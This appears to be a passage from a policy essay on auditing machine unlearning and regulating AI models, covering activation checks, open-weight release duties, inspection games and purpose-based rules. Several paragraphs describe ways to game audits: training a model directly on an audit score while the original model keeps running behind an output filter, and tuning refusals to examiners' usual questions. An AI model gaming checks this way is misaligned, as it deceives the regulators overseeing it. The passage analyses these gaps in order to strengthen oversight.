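Zhou and colleagues propose checking a model's activations instead of its answers. Their software runs the original and the unlearned model on the pictures to be forgotten and on comparable pictures to be kept. It measures which units respond, how far each picture's internal representation has moved, which other pictures' representations it now resembles, and how closely it still groups with those of the same kind. The developer passes if at least two of these measures change markedly more for the forgotten pictures than for the others.

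This check gave the right verdict on 98.9% of genuine requests to forget a category and 94.9% of requests to forget particular pictures, and it caught more than 99% of the fakes. It took about four seconds on a small model. But Zhou and colleagues counted a verdict as right if the check accepted a model that had been through a recognised unlearning method. They did not require proof that the information was gone, so a method that scrambles the activations and leaves the knowledge recoverable might pass. The check also accepted 84% of category requests and 65% of requests to forget particular pictures even when the experimenters had removed only three-quarters of the requested pictures.

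An auditor would need both models and a way to record their activations, so the developer would have to keep the model it was supposed to replace, at least until the audit ended. The auditor would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. Nobody has shown that this check works on language models. The activation test that Peleg and colleagues designed for language models is also fast, needing only two passes through the model per question, but its readings meant different things for different attacks.

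Developers can also optimise for an internal measure once they know it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want developers to give people evidence of deletion. Their audit score compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token of an answer. The score is good if the probabilities have fallen much more for deleted data than for retained data. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested scored well while also forgetting the data, keeping the model's other abilities and hiding from outsiders what had been deleted.

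If a method scores badly, their solution first trains the unlearned model directly on the audit score until its average logarithmic gap on deleted answers reaches about 6, which makes each token roughly 400 times less probable. The original model then drafts the answers for users, and the system compares each draft with the unlearned model and rejects any that seems to contain deleted information. With this system, every method scored about as well on the audit as a model retrained without the data, even though the original model, which learned from all the deleted data, was still running. A law that adopted this score as proof of removal would therefore accept a system that only filters the original model's output.

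### Stricter duties for released weights

The law can demand more of a developer that plans to publish its weights. Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, propose judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. They would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model. Under their framework, auditors would need full access to the weights and would have to simulate malicious fine-tuning. Depending on the risk, the developer could publish the weights, release the model in stages, or suspend the release. GLM-5.3, for example, went first to selected security partners for testing, then to other users through an online service, and its weights were published last.

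Under such a system the developer pays for the tests and bears the delay, and independent researchers may have to wait for models they could have studied. The system also gives the developer a reason to remove dangerous material early, because filtering the training data is, according to Tse and colleagues, among the most durable defences available. But the framework is voluntary, and one of the two organisations behind it would have to apply it to its own products.

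Developers could exploit the way such rules compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an approach that counts only the risk a release adds to what is already available. Each developer can then claim that its model adds little to the previous release, but the report warns that small increases can add up to a large one. A developer might also keep its weights private and sell almost unrestricted fine-tuning, so the stricter duties should cover that service too. Failed attacks during testing are least reassuring for open-weight models, because attackers can keep trying for years after a test that lasted weeks.

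### How often should regulators inspect?

A test influences a developer only if the developer expects to face it. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model auditing as a game between an auditor and a company. The company decides how thoroughly to unlearn. For a given level of thoroughness, its loss of model quality grows with the square of the share of data it has to delete, so doubling that share quadruples the loss. The auditor decides how intensively to inspect, knowing that each test can miss a violation, and fines the company if any test detects one.

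In this model, the auditor does better by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping that secret. It can also inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the company then unlearns less thoroughly and is easier to catch. The analysis relies on mathematical guarantees of unlearning that developers do not have for large language models, so regulators should treat it as a rough guide. An auditor that announces how intensively it will inspect should still keep its questions secret.

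### Rules based on purpose

Developers can work to a test even when its questions are secret. McBarnet reviews what British and Australian authorities tried when they had the same problem with tax and company accounts. One British accounting standard required companies to report the substance of their transactions, not just their legal form. Company law also required accounts to give "a true and fair view", even if directors had to depart from a specific rule to do so. Australia adopted a general anti-avoidance rule, which can override literal compliance with tax law.

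An AI law could similarly bar developers from relying on a measure that passes the official test but leaves the material easy to recover for the people the law aims to stop. This would cover a developer that trained a model to refuse only the examiners' usual questions and then published its weights.

British experience suggests that such clauses achieve less than their drafters hope. The accounting standard took nine years and four drafts because critics called it vague and impractical. Companies asked for guidance, and some treated the examples they received as new rules to work around. In the *Ramsay* tax case, judges rejected a circle of loans and share deals that had "no business purpose" and was "all over by lunch". Advisers responded by giving later schemes a business purpose, recording it in the minutes, and spreading the deals over a longer time. An AI developer could do the same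 by keeping a file that explains how each filter serves safety.

Regulators may also be afraid to use broad powers. The British panel that enforced accounting rules announced that it would use the true-and-fair principle against creative compliance, but had not done so by 2001. If it lost in court, other companies would copy the winner. Winning could also encourage avoidance. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors who had included in their group accounts a company that they effectively controlled but had not yet fully acquired. Other firms then cited the case as a reason to leave orphan subsidiaries out of their accounts. McBarnet still sees some value in uncertainty, since companies may be more cautious when they cannot tell how far a power reaches.

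Critics object that vague duties are unfair because they give officials too much discretion and let them punish conduct that looked lawful at the time. This objection is especially strong for AI because a new extraction technique may reveal material that no test could find when the developer released the model. Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by using precise tests to decide fines and reserving the broad duty for orders to fix or withdraw a model. A developer that passed the tests would be presumed to comply unless a regulator showed that the material was easy to recover.

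### Reasonable best efforts

Bogen and colleagues do not expect unlearning methods to improve significantly soon, so they advise judges and policymakers to decide what counts as reasonable best efforts under each law. A regulator might expect a developer to remove specific data from the model and suppress related outputs. If the developer had done both properly but something similar still appeared, the regulator would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable steps instead of seeking a massive fine. They also want researchers to evaluate each method against the relevant law and to test filters as part of the whole system. They warn that no method will produce a model that can do "everything but X".

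This is sensible for failures in outputs, since even a model trained without the data may reconstruct it. It is riskier as a standard for removal. Most developers rely on filters, and judges could come to regard that common practice as reasonable, much as they accepted employers' grievance procedures. Many of the paper's authors worked at Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient standard, although many academics also contributed.

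Lawmakers could make the standard firmer by tying it to when the developer learned of the problem. Filtering known dangerous material out of the data before training takes few resources, so a developer would need a good reason for skipping it. If a valid request for erasure arrives after release, the developer could suppress the material at once, leave it out of the next model, and retire the old model by a deadline. These later steps would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so for those models most of the effort has to come before release.
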